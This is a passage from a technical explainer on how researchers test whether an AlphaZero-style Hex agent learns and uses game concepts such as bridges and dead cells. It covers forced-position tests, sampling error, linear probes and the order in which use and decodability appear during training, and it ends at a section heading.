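Suppose the mean logit is $-6$ and the standard deviation is 2. If e5 has a logit of $-3$, it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it counts even if the agent plays another move with a logit of $-1$.

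This curve rises first. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent picks up "pre-conceptual" information, which it becomes able to act on about 60% of the way through training. However, part of the early rise comes from the measure itself. The move with the highest logit is nearly always more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the measure counts almost every board the agent passes, as well as boards where the correct move ranks second or fifth. The chance level is also higher. If the logits follow a bell curve, about 16% of moves clear the threshold, or seven out of 45, whereas only one move passes the bridge test. The early rise is a sign of partial learning only where the curve is clearly above 16%.

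### The sampling error of a pass rate

If the agent's true pass rate on boards of one kind is $p$, the rate measured on $n$ independent boards has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 0.03. About 95% of measured rates would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or roughly 6 percentage points. Pooling the three seeds gives 300 boards and divides the standard error by $\sqrt{3}$.

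| True pass rate | 95% margin, 100 boards | 95% margin, 300 boards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±5.7 points |
| 80% | ±7.8 points | ±4.5 points |
| 90% | ±5.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| 95% | ±4.3 points | ±2.5 points |

The formula breaks down at a perfect score, where it gives an error of zero. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 boards in a row ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). A perfect score on 100 boards is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a perfect score on 300 boards with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

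These margins are too small to affect the main result, a rise from near chance to near perfect. They matter more for comparisons between concepts. If the agent passes 90% of the boards for one concept and 80% for another, with 100 boards each, the difference has a standard error of 5 points and is barely distinguishable from chance. The comparison between the search and the policy head is more precise, because both are tested on the same boards and one can count the boards where their results differ.

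The margins of error reflect only the variation among boards generated by this program. Testing more of these boards would narrow the margins but would not show how the agent replies to intrusions in its own games.

### What a search can find without a bridge

In the bridge test, the correct reply wins immediately. A search that tries e5 once therefore detects Black's win from the rules, even if the network does not represent the bridge.

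*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) studies an agent that plays Hex on a 7×7 board without tree search. The agent scores each legal move by the actual result if the move ends the game, and otherwise by its network's estimate of the new position. On a 9×9 board, such an agent with an untrained network whose estimates were near zero would still play e5, because that move wins and scores $+1$ while every other move scores near zero. It would pass every bridge test without having learned anything about Hex.

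Jones's search, with only 64 nodes, is less thorough and can miss a winning move if the policy head gives it a low probability. The rules and the size of the search were the same at every checkpoint, so if these were enough to pass the tests, the agent would have passed as often at the start of training as at the end. It did not, so the network must have contributed something. That contribution could be modest. The policy head may only have given e5 a high enough probability for the search to try it, perhaps because e5 lies next to long chains of both colours.

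Larger templates require more search. Proving the ladder escape win by brute force on a board with 45 empty cells would mean searching $45 \times 44 \times 43$ three-move sequences, or about 85,000. A search of 64 nodes must instead rely on the network either to pick out the right moves or to recognise the position after the first move as good for Black. Passing the ladder escape test is therefore better evidence of learning than passing the bridge test, although the bridge is the most natural example to cite.

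Varying the size of the search would be one way to measure how much it contributes. Jones did this for playing strength, with searches from 1 to 512 nodes, and found that ten times as much computation in training made up for about 15 times less in play, until the search was down to a single node. Testing the forced boards with the same range of search sizes would show which concepts the agent still handles as the search shrinks, without any new training.

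### Seven concepts or one general skill

Lovering and colleagues raise another objection to their own tests. In every forced position, the opponent has a nearly finished chain and the agent must stop it. An agent could have learned to block such chains in general, and would then seem to use seven concepts without relying on any particular one.

They reply that pass rates differ between concepts, whereas an agent relying on one general skill should do about equally well on every test. This counts against a simple rule that either works or fails everywhere. It is weaker evidence against a general skill that works better on easier positions, because the tests differ in difficulty. The bridge needs one correct move, the ladder escape needs two, and some templates may allow more than one good response. A single skill at blocking chains would also produce different pass rates if the agent's search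 were more reliable one move ahead than three. The reply would be convincing if pass rates still differed between concepts whose tests take the same number of moves to win.

A more direct check uses the example board after White's intrusion, but with Black's lower stones shifted one column to the right, from d6–d9 to e6–e9, and White's stones left in place. Black now has a straight column with a single hole at e5, and e5 is again the only move that wins for Black and the only one that stops White. But e4 and e6 share only one neighbouring cell, so they never formed a bridge. If the agent learned to pass these boards at the same point in training as the bridge boards, the bridge test measures the ability to fill a decisive gap. A clear difference in timing would suggest that the agent had learned something about the bridge shape.

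Lovering and colleagues regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for using a concept. It is necessary only because the positions force the move. An agent that could reliably use a bridge would not lose a game in which one reply along the bridge wins, so failing on a forced board is evidence against reliable use. On an unforced board, even an agent with perfect command of bridges may fail. The other explanations for a pass remain possible on both kinds of board, and they are fairly plausible for the bridge.

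### What the policy head's own move adds

The policy head produces its preferred move without the external search, so when that move is correct, search during the test cannot have found it. The policy-only score is therefore the best evidence in these tests that the network itself contains what is needed for the reply. This score rose during training in all four agents.

That it rose later than the score after search is what one would expect, since the policy head learns by imitating the search. (Whether the probes improve before or after the moves do is a separate matter.)

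Still, the policy head may have learned the general skill rather than the concept. It could pick e5 because a stone there joins two long chains, and a policy-only score would then be just as high on the board with the straight column. The network could also look ahead internally even with the external search switched off. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-like chess engine, without its search to see whether it has learned to consider future moves internally. A Hex network could in principle do something similar for one or two moves. The policy-only score therefore rules out the external search as the source of the move, but it doesn't show how the network chose it.

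### Positions with proven winning moves

Another kind of test starts from real games. For a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, Daliri (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on 6×6 and 8×8 boards. To compare them faster than full games against MoHex would allow, he used a set of positions for which MoHex's solver had proved which moves win.

For each board size, Daliri had his best agent play 1,000 games against MoHex. Without duplicates, 75 games remained on the 6×6 board and 468 on the 8×8 board. He had the solver work out the result of every legal move in every position from these games, nearly half a million moves for the 8×8 board. He kept positions with few winning moves, preferred those that took the solver longest, and spread the selection over different stages of the game. This left 200 positions for 6×6 and 500 for 8×8, half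 with Black to move and half with White.

In each position, the agent runs a search of 1,000 simulations and then makes one move. Its score, the *winning-move selection ratio*, is the share of positions in which it picks a proven winning move. If a position has two to four winning moves among 50 legal ones, a random player succeeds 4% to 8% of the time.

Daliri compared ordinary training with training in which every game began from a randomly chosen opening of up to three stones. The forced openings were meant to show the agents positions they would otherwise rarely reach. The table gives the highest score any checkpoint reached.

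| Board and player to move | Ordinary training | Best agent with forced openings |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6, Black | 85% | 100% |
| 6×6, White | 89% | 100% |
| 8×8, Black | 48.4% | 72.8% |
| 8×8, White | 52.0% | 75.6% |

These peaks somewhat overstate the agents' ability, since each is the best score among 101 or 201 checkpoints tested on the same positions. One 6×6 agent reached 99% with Black to move but had fallen back to 90% by the end of training. Even so, the gap between the board sizes is far too large to be noise. On the 8×8 board, the best agents still gave away the win in about a quarter of the won positions, even with a search many times larger than the one in Lovering and colleagues' tests.

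Lovering and colleagues handle slow wins by forcing the position so that only the template's reply wins, while Daliri accepts every winning move. Boige and colleagues do much the same as Daliri with 445 positions on the 7×7 board, again using MoHex, which determines only whether a move wins, not how quickly. Neither Daliri's test nor theirs penalizes an agent for taking longer to win. However, a move can count as correct without involving any particular template. An agent could ignore an intruded bridge, win on the other side of the board, and get full credit.

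A wrong answer is equally hard to trace to one concept. The agent has turned a won position into a lost one, which is a more serious fault than wasting a move, but the cause might be a missed ladder, a misjudged edge template or a plan that no guide has named. The 75.6% therefore measures how well an agent chooses moves in hard positions, not how well it uses bridges specifically. It also cannot be compared directly with the pass rates of Jones's agents, because Daliri's agents had different networks and training as well as different test positions.

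The two kinds of test hardly overlap. On the 8×8 board, Daliri left out all positions with exactly one winning move, because that move is often obvious. On both boards, he favoured positions that took the solver a long time. A forced bridge position has exactly one winning move, and the solver finds it immediately. Daliri's selection therefore excludes almost exactly the positions that Lovering and colleagues built. His reason for excluding them also bears on their result, because playing a move that is obvious to any competent player is weak evidence that the network uses a particular concept.

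His method could, however, be used to test single concepts. The solver's answers cover every position in the source games, including those he discarded. A program could search these positions for intruded bridges and keep those in which saving the bridge is the only winning move but does not end the game. The agent would still have to save the bridge or lose, but its search could no longer find the reply by reaching a finished game one move later. White would also often have no nearly finished chain to block.

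## Why the agent fills dead and captured cells

Each positive template gives its owner a winning reply, so a forced position can test for it. A dead cell has no such reply, because no stone placed there can affect who wins. A test can only check whether the agent leaves the cell empty. The agent filled the cell in about a quarter of the tests. Whether this is a weakness depends on when it happened, because a wasted move is harmless in some positions and loses the game in others.

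### A cell that cannot matter

Take the cell c3, with black stones on four of its six neighbours:

```
row 2          c2 B      d2 B
row 3     b3 B      c3 ?      d3 B
row 4          b4 .      c4 .
```

The three empty cells all touch one another, and the pattern is traditionally called the useless triangle. A white chain through c3 would have to pass through b4 and c4, because black stones occupy every other neighbour of c3. But b4 touches c4, so the chain holds together without c3. A black stone on c3 would add no connection either, because the four black stones already form a chain that touches b4 at one end and c4 at the other.

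Henderson and Hayward (2013) give the general definition of a dead cell in *Captured-Reversible Moves and Star Decomposition Domination in Hex*. A cell is live if there is at least one way to fill all the empty cells with the two players' colours such that changing that cell's colour changes the winner. Otherwise it is dead. Stones never leave the board, so a dead cell stays dead for the rest of the game.

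It also follows that nobody has to play in a dead cell, because an unfinished game always has a live one. If all the remaining empty cells were dead, filling them and then changing their colors one at a time would never change the winner. One player would therefore win even if the opponent got every one of those cells, so that player must already have a complete chain and the game must be over.

Black has captured a set of empty cells if Black, moving second within the set, can ensure that every cell ends up black or dead. The smallest edge template is an example. On a 9×9 board, it could be a black stone on d8 with c9 and d9 empty between it and Black's bottom side. If White takes c9, Black replies at d9. The white stone then has black on four consecutive sides (d8, d9 and the two sides facing the edge of the board), so it sits in a useless triangle and is dead. If White takes d9 instead,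 Black kills that stone by playing c9. Both cells therefore count as black already.

Lovering and colleagues describe a captured cell more loosely, as one that a player can make dead. Seymour shows why the stricter definition matters, using a pair of cells where Black can kill a white stone on one but not the other. Only the first belongs to Black, and only for play on one side of it. Captures can also spread. In Seymour's example, a black stone on c2 captures c1 and d1 above it. Filling those in captures a1 and b1, and then a2 and b2, so a single stone takes the whole corner.

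### Why the study used templates

Checking the definition of a dead cell directly takes far too long. On a board with 45 empty cells, there are $2^{44}$, or about 18 trillion, ways to fill the other 44. A better method is to look for a path. Van Rijswijck (2006) proves in *Set Colouring Games* that a cell is live exactly when it lies on a possible winning chain that has no shortcut around it. The white chain through b4, c3 and c4 fails this condition because b4 and c4 touch.

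Finding such a chain can still be hard. Its two halves, one from the cell to each side of the board, must not touch each other, so every choice in one half restricts the other. Björnsson, Hayward and colleagues (2007), in *Dead Cell Analysis in Hex and the Shannon Game*, proved that recognising dead cells is NP-complete in the Shannon game, which extends Hex from the hexagonal board to any network of points. Every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the network grows. When Henderson and Hayward wrote, it was unknown whether the networks that arise from actual Hex positions are any easier. Van Rijswijck also gives a network in which removing one point kills another point arbitrarily far away but none of the removed point's neighbours, so inspecting a cell's surroundings could not detect every such case.

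An exact calculation is probably feasible on a 9×9 board, since these results concern how the computation grows with board size. But templates are simpler, and a program can draw them at will. Van Rijswijck lists five essentially different arrangements of a cell's immediate neighbours that make it dead whatever the rest of the board contains. These templates never label a live cell dead, but they can miss dead cells. Repeatedly filling in captured cells and matching the templates again catches almost all the dead cells that occur in practice.

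Any cell the test marks as dead is therefore certainly useless. The agent may also waste moves on other cells that the test does not track.

### What the 25% counts

Lovering and colleagues gave the agent boards containing a dead-cell or captured-cell template, again 100 for each of three seeds. The agent plays both colours, with no intrusion or expected reply, until one side completes a chain. It passes if neither side ever fills the marked cells. The pass rate rose during training but levelled off, and at the end the agent still made pointless moves in about 25% of tests. With 300 boards, the sampling margin on that figure is about 5 points either way. In the supplement, they plot results from the same test for all four agents and conclude that the agents do not fully use the negative concepts.

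The 25% is a share of games, not moves. If a game lasts another 30 moves and each has the same chance of landing on the marked cell, a chance of just under 1% per move is enough to produce the 25%.

To judge the figure, one needs the rate for a player who moves at random, and the study does not report it. It is easy to estimate. Suppose the board has $N$ empty cells and the players fill $m$ of them before the game ends. If the moves are random, any particular cell is among those filled with probability of about

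$$\frac{m}{N}.$$

With two captured cells, the test fails if either is filled, which has a probability of about

$$1 - \frac{(N-m)(N-m-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

For a board with 45 empty cells, this gives:

| Moves until the game ends | Random player fills one dead cell | Random player fills at least one of two captured cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 40% |
| 20 | 44% | 70% |
| 30 | 67% | 89% |
| 40 | 89% | 99% |

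Interpreting this result requires knowing how long the games last, which the study doesn't give either. A failure rate of 25% is far better than chance if the agent usually needs 30 moves to finish, but if it finishes in about ten, it does no better on dead cells than random play over the same number of moves.

A barely trained agent plays almost at random, so the earliest checkpoints can serve as a rough substitute for a random player. The pass rate improved with further training, but part of the improvement could come from shorter games, because weak players take longer to connect and so have more chances to fill the marked cell.

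The rule for captured cells also counts some necessary moves as failures. Seymour notes that a player who has effectively won may have to fill their own captured cells to finish the game if the opponent does not resign, and in self-play neither side resigns. For example, if the stone on d8 is Black's only link to the bottom side, Black has to fill a captured cell, c9 or d9, to complete the chain and win. A player can always avoid filling dead cells, so the dead-cell result is clearer evidence of pointless play.

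### When a wasted move loses the game

Henderson and Hayward sort Hex positions into three kinds by who wins with perfect play: Black no matter who moves next, White no matter who moves next, or whoever moves next. Hex has no positions in which whoever moves next loses, because having the move is never a disadvantage.

A stone on a dead cell has no effect on the position and gives the turn to the opponent, so it amounts to passing. Passing doesn't change who wins if the position is already decided, meaning that the same player wins whoever moves next, but it loses the game if the winner depends on whose turn it is.

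On the forced bridge board from the previous section, a single White move separates the case where filling a dead cell is harmless from the case where it loses. Before White intrudes, Black has stones on e4 and d6, and both d5 and e5 are empty. Either cell completes Black's chain, so Black can fill a dead cell elsewhere and still win. Once White has a stone on d5, both players need e5. If Black fills the dead cell now, White takes e5 and wins.

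Captured cells differ slightly from dead cells. Henderson and Hayward prove that playing in one's own captured set is equivalent to passing. A move into the opponent's captured set, however, need not lose a turn. If the opponent replies inside the set, the new stone is useless, but the player who placed it moves again in an equivalent position. That player loses a turn only if the opponent can safely ignore the move.

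### No incentive to finish

Lovering and colleagues attribute the wasted moves to the lack of any reward for winning sooner. In a won position, every move that keeps the win, including filling a dead cell, has the same true value, $+1$.

In the first of the two endgames from the previous section, Black can win at once or build another bridge. The search assigned the immediate win a value of 1 and the bridge an only slightly lower value, but it still usually selected the bridge.

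The search rule may explain this behavior. When moves have equal estimated values, only the exploration bonus differs between them, so the search visits them roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If the policy head gives the bridge a probability of 0.6 and the winning move 0.2 (invented numbers), the bridge gets about three times as many visits. The policy head then trains on a target that nearly matches its own output, so training does little to change the preference. A habit of playing slow moves in won positions could arise by accident early in training and persist because it never causes a loss.

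In the second endgame, Black needs three more moves to finish, one for each bridge, but the agent took more than three in 49 of 100 continuations. If the chance of wasting a move were the same at each of the three steps, it would be about one in five.

MoHex would not do this, because its programmers gave it a rule to connect the winning player's stones. It wins the first endgame immediately. The difference comes from that rule and does not show that MoHex evaluates the position better.

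Lovering and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, may have done something similar in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called its play at move 167 of 211 slack. AlphaGo also maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory.

The explanation also applies to the losing side. If every move leads to a loss, all moves have the value $-1$, so filling a dead cell is no worse than any other move. Because the agent plays both colours in these tests, some of the failures may be pointless moves by a side whose position was already lost.

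### Poor representation, indifference or error

Another possible explanation is that the network represents dead and captured cells badly. Probes for these cells had lower selectivity than probes for the long-term versions of the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span. Pattern size does not explain the difference, since a useless triangle has four stones, as many as a crescent or a span.

Poor representation and indifference are compatible explanations. If filling a dead cell rarely changes the result, training puts little pressure on the network to recognise one. Undecided positions add some pressure, because a wasted move there loses, but the network can avoid the mistake without representing deadness. When only one of 45 moves wins, a dead cell is one of the 44 losing moves, and a policy head that favours the winning move will avoid them all. Conventional Hex programs, by contrast, identify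 dead cells specifically to exclude them from the search.

Lovering and colleagues do not settle the question. They write that the agent is sometimes "either blind or agnostic to a winning move", and suggest that the weaker encoding may itself result from the agent having no reason to avoid wasted moves. They also warn people who hope to learn from such programs that a concept can be provable and useful to humans and still matter little to a very strong agent.

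The agent may also be making real mistakes by filling dead cells in undecided positions. Its 92.2% win rate as Black against MoHex suggests that such mistakes are rare in ordinary games. But the stones on the test boards are partly random, and the agent may judge these boards less well than positions that arise from its own play.

Indifference is the most plausible main cause. In the two endgames, the agent wasted moves when it was certain to win and no dead-cell template was involved, so the habit is more general than a failure to recognise dead cells. But these are only two positions, chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how much of the 25% has the same cause. If indifference were the only cause, the agent should fill dead cells about as often as other pointless cells in won positions. A clearly higher or lower rate would mean that the network treats dead cells differently.

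### Two experiments that would separate the explanations

Lovering and colleagues report neither of the following experiments, though both look affordable.

One would sort the failures by their consequences. For each move that filled a marked cell, a solver would work out who wins the preceding position with Black to move and who wins it with White to move. If the answers agree, the position was decided and the move cost nothing. If they differ, the agent threw away a win. (An intrusion into the opponent's captured set needs one more check, of the position after the move, since it doesn't always lose a turn.)

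A failure rate of 25% on 300 boards gives about 75 cases per concept, or 150 solver runs. In *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, Fabiano and Hayward (2020) solved individual opening moves on the 8×8 board using Benzene, a public software package that contains both MoHex and a solver. Each search covered roughly 90,000 to 380,000 positions. A 9×9 board with many stones already in place should usually be much easier to solve.

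If 95% of all turns in these games fall in decided positions, we would expect about 95% of the failures there by chance. The rate of filling per turn, calculated separately for decided and undecided positions, would therefore be more informative than a count of failures. The value head could help explain any failures in undecided positions. One could use it to evaluate the same position with the opponent to move, which is a loss for the agent. If it evaluates that position as won for the agent, it wrongly treats passing as safe. If it evaluates the position as lost, but as won once the agent's stone is on the dead cell, it wrongly treats the stone as useful.

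If the agent almost never filled dead or captured cells in undecided positions, that would rule out real mistakes as the main cause. It would not show whether the cause is poor representation or indifference, because an agent that finds the winning move avoids dead cells whether or not it recognises them.

The other experiment would retrain the agent with a reward for winning sooner. A simple way is to replace the result $z$ with $\gamma^{t} z$, where $t$ is the number of moves left in the game and $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. A wasted move delays the win by two moves, one for each player. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this lowers the value by about 2%, which is barely larger than the differences between the agent's estimates in the second endgame. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the reduction is about 6%, which should be easier to learn from.

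A stronger incentive also changes what counts as good play. With $\gamma = 0.97$, a certain win in 15 moves is worth 0.63. A gamble that ends in five moves, with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, is worth 0.69, so the agent would prefer the gamble. The experiment should therefore check the new agent's strength against MoHex. Since Jones trained a 9×9 agent to perfect play in less than three hours, the experiment could try several values of $\gamma$, with several random seeds for each.

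The test should count only moves by the winning side. Suppose the winner has three bridges left, as in the second endgame. Whether the loser intrudes on a bridge or fills a dead cell, the winner completes a bridge on the next move. The game takes equally long either way, so even a loser rewarded for holding out would have no reason to prefer the intrusion.

If the winner stopped filling dead cells and the probes' selectivity for those cells rose to the level of the other long-term templates, the missing incentive would explain both the wasted moves and the weak encoding. If the wasted moves stopped but selectivity stayed low, the agent would have learned to avoid dead cells without representing them in a form that a linear probe can read. If the winner kept filling dead cells but otherwise finished quickly, indifference could not be the explanation, and poor representation would become more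 likely.

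## Which comes first in training, use or decodability

Lovering and colleagues compared pass rates on the behavioural tests with probe accuracy across the checkpoints. Pass rates began to improve first, although one might expect an agent to represent a bridge before it can use one. Probe accuracy followed, and both converged near the end of training. The researchers dated the start of an improvement to the checkpoint at which a score was 5% above its baseline.

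Ladder escapes and bottlenecks were exceptions, because the probes detected them easily. Those probes may have relied on how close the stones were to a side, so these results are weak evidence about when the network learned ladders.

Early in training, the agent got better at acting on the other templates, while the probes could decode them hardly better than at the start. This looks like the reverse of "decodable but unused", and it can happen because the scores for use and decodability come from different parts of the agent.

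| Score | What produces it |
|---|---|
| Pass rate with search | The network's two heads, plus a search that applies the rules of Hex |
| Pass rate of the policy head alone | The network up to and including the policy head |
| Probe accuracy | The activations of one layer, plus a classifier that the researchers trained |

The claim about order compares the first row with the third.

### How the network learns from the search

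Lovering and colleagues attribute the order to how the agent trains. They say the search, which applies the exact rules, finds a concept first, and the network absorbs it as the policy head learns to copy the search. They add that the order could have been different, because the value head trains on game results and the network might have come to represent templates through it before the search could use them.

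Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, demonstrated this kind of learning on a 9×9 Hex board. Their first search used no neural network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each with random moves, so all its information came from the rules. They trained a network to predict the search's move distribution on 100,000 positions, then added three more batches of the same size. Playing without search, the final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the original search.

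In that experiment the search came first, because it was playing before there was a network to guide it. Jones's agents are a less clear case because their search does not finish games with random moves. It evaluates unfinished positions with the value head, whose estimates are uninformative at the start of training. At that stage only finished games give it reliable information, and a 64-node search reaches them only near the end of play. The forced bridge test is one move from the end, so it is about the most favourable case for the search.

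### Only the network changed between checkpoints

The search was the same at every checkpoint, so even in the tests with search, the pass rate rose because the network changed. The network therefore became better at guiding the search before the templates became easier to decode with probes.

That better guidance need not involve bridges. Suppose an untrained value head rates some useless move highly. Jones's low exploration coefficient could then keep the search returning to that move, and it might never try the winning cell e5. Once the value head learns that positions with a nearly finished enemy chain are bad, the search tries e5 and finds the win. The agent now passes the test, although the network may still not represent the bridge.

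The policy head alone has less room to act on something that a probe cannot read. Jones describes a network with a single output layer, so the policy head presumably scores each move by a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, as a linear probe does. A probe with the policy head's weights would pick e5 whenever the policy head does. In principle, then, the correct move is decodable by the time the policy head starts to play it, although a probe trained on few boards might not find those weights. The template can still become decodable later than that, because the researchers trained their probes to detect whether a board contains a bridge, not which move to play.

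### Why one threshold may favour behaviour

Probe accuracy starts from a higher baseline than pass rates do. Guessing gives a probe 50% accuracy, and information in the raw board often allows higher accuracy, as the rule about nearby stones showed for the bridge. A player who moves at random passes a bridge test only about 2% of the time. The axes in the supplement's charts also start at different values, with probe accuracy running from 0.6 to 1.0 and pass rates from 0 to 1.

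A 5% rise is a small part of the way from 2% to 100%, but a large part of the way from 70% to 95%. Suppose both scores improve at exactly the same time, and by checkpoint $t$ each has completed a share

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t-12)/1.5}}$$

of its total rise. Let the pass rate be $2\% + 98\% \times f(t)$ and the probe accuracy $70\% + 25\% \times f(t)$. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the criterion matters.

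| Criterion for an improvement | Pass rate meets it at checkpoint | Probe accuracy meets it at checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the starting value | 2 | 10 |
| 5 percentage points | 8 | 10 |
| Half of the total rise | 12 | 12 |

Lovering and colleagues do not specify whether their 5% is relative or absolute. Behaviour counts as coming first here under either reading, although neither score leads the other. The relative reading is also very sensitive to noise. An agent with a true pass rate of 2% passes three or more of 100 boards about a third of the time, and a change from two passes to three is a 50% rise.

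Averaging may add to the effect. Each point in the chart is a mean over seeds and, where both exist, over the short-term and long-term versions of a concept. The behavioural tests connect the template to the sides, so they correspond to the short-term version. If the long-term probes improve later, including them makes the probing average rise later. Lovering and colleagues write that the search seems to lead especially on the four interior templates, which are the only positive concepts with a long-term version.

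The supplement gives another reason to think the gap is small. It reports that probe accuracy improves along with the agent's Elo rating, and that Elo rises when the agent starts to use the concepts. If probe accuracy and concept use both rise with Elo, they cannot be far apart in training. Still, these comparisons are rough, and because the checkpoints are exponentially spaced, even a two-checkpoint gap may represent a large increase in computation.

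The reported order may still be right, and the account of search and imitation makes it plausible. But the chart would look the same whether behaviour really came first or the two scores rose together.

### The opposite order in language models

Studies of language models usually find that a probe can decode a concept before the model uses it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints, on sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". In the largest model they tested, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly by training step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. They attribute the gap to the output layer, which has to learn to turn what the earlier layers already encode into predictions.

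Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports the same order for small networks that learn to copy, sort and calculate. One network got no complete answers right when copying five digits, although a probe could predict 81% of the individual output tokens. This comparison favours the probe, which is scored on single tokens while the network is scored on whole answers. If the probe's errors were independent, its predictions would get all five digits right only about 35% of the time ($0.81^5$), which still leaves a gap, but a much smaller one. Billa acknowledges that the two scores measure different things and notes that some probes score highly on networks with random weights.

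These models also have no external search that could find an answer before the network does, and the probes' labels either are the answers or determine them. A Hex template label does not give the winning move. The results therefore do not contradict the Hex study, but they show how strongly the order of use and decodability can depend on what researchers measure.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a closer comparison. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without external search. Its probes predict where the agent will move and where it will push each box. Over the first fifth of training, these plans became easier to decode as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time before its first move. This is what one would expect if search is why use came before decodability in Hex. However,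 the plans are defined by the agent's later moves, so the two measures are not fully independent.

### Measurements that would settle the order

The most direct comparison would set the policy head's own pass rate against the accuracy of the short-term probes. Both concern the network without its external search. To put them on a common scale, let $m(t)$ be either score at checkpoint $t$, with $0$ the untrained network and $T$ the end of training, and calculate

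$$g(t) = \frac{m(t) - m(0)}{m(T) - m(0)} .$$

Each score then runs from 0 to 1, and one can compare when the scores reach 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If behaviour leads at all three levels, the choice of threshold does not explain its lead. When He and colleagues date improvements in the output layer, they also require a score to stay above its threshold for three successive checkpoints.

This scale does not work for a score that hardly rises. A ladder probe that started at 96% could not improve by five points, and on $g$ a one-point change would look like a large part of the probe's development. Such probes need harder negative examples before anyone can tell when they develop.

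Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares what probes can recover from the network's layers and from its input. For Hex, this would mean tracking how much more accurate each layer's probe is than a probe on the raw board. A chart of the best layer's accuracy can hide early learning because the raw board counts as a layer, so the charted accuracy never falls below the raw board's. If the raw board gave 70%, a hidden layer could improve from 60% to 69% without changing the chart.

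For the same agent, the date at which "use" begins depends as much on the type of score as on the threshold. In Billa's networks, the log-probability of the correct answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. Similarly, in the Hex study, the logit of the correct move rises before the agent starts to choose that move. A fair comparison would therefore pair a graded score for the policy head with a graded score for the probe.

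Averages can also hide what happens on individual boards. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether a Pythia model could recall which of six items a prompt had assigned to a name. At step 1,000, the model was wrong on 330 of 400 trials, and the probe was right on 75 of those. At step 143,000, the model was wrong on 272 trials, and the probe was right on 225 of those. For Hex, one could count the opposite cases, boards on which the policy head plays the correct reply but the probe fails to detect the template. If use comes first, early checkpoints should have more of these boards than would be expected if the policy head's success and the probe's were unrelated.

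Retraining the agent with 16, 64 and 256 search nodes would test whether the network learns templates by copying the search. If it does, the agents should differ in how far the search is ahead of the policy head and the probes. Jones's short training times suggest that this is feasible, although searching 256 nodes would slow training.

### When the first layer learns the board

A fully connected network also has to learn which cells are neighbours. Lovering and colleagues looked for this information in the first layer's weights. A stone on c6 switches on one input, which the main agent's first layer multiplies by 512 weights, one for each neuron. These 512 numbers are the cell's embedding. The researchers used only the embeddings for stones of the player to move.

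The dot product of two embeddings,

$$w_c \cdot w_d = \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{c,k}\, w_{d,k},$$

is large when stones on cells $c$ and $d$ push the same neurons in the same direction. In an untrained network it has nothing to do with distance on the board. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the highest dot products nearly matched the true neighbours. They later matched completely and then deviated slightly, and at the final checkpoint the differences were along the upper and lower edges.

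To follow this development, the researchers ranked the cells by dot product and compared the ranking with the true distances, using normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In its standard form, every cell has a relevance $r$, which is higher for closer cells, and

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i r_i^{*} / \log_2(i+1)} .$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the cell in place $i$ of the ranking, and $r_i^{*}$ is the relevance of the cell that belongs there. A perfect ranking scores 1, but poor rankings can also score quite high. For example, if three cells have relevance 3, 2 and 1, the reversed order still scores 0.79.

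The NDCG first improved about halfway through training, after results on the behavioural tests had begun to improve. Lovering and colleagues suggest that concepts of different complexity develop in parallel. They conclude that this timing rules out a simple sequence in which the agent learns the board first and the concepts later.

The conclusion holds if the first layer must contain an accurate map before the agent can pass any tests, but it is weaker if a partial map is enough. The NDCG charts run from about 0.92 to 0.98, so if the score starts at 0.92 and the 5% criterion applies here too, an improvement would count only once the score reached 0.966, about three quarters of the way up that range. Later layers could also combine neighbouring cells whose embeddings are not similar. The search doesn't need a learned map, because the rules it uses already specify which cells touch. The policy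 head doesn't get this information from the rules, so its pass rate would again be the better comparison.

Lovering and colleagues repeat the charts of order and board structure for the three other agents, two with fewer layers and one with narrower layers, but they do not state in the text whether behaviour comes first in each case. If the order were the same in all four agents, it would be less likely to be an accident of one training run. The doubt about the threshold would remain, because it applies to all four comparisons.

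## How interventions test whether a represented concept drives the move

Lovering and colleagues did not test the strongest claim about the bridge, that the network uses its representation of the bridge to choose moves, because they never altered the activations to see whether a move changed.

No one appears to have published such an intervention on a Hex network since then. The same five researchers wrote another manuscript in 2023, *Where, when & which concepts does AlphaZero learn?*, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unpublished. However, the methods are well established, and researchers have used them on networks that play Othello, play Go or solve Sudoku.

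### Erasing the direction that a probe reads

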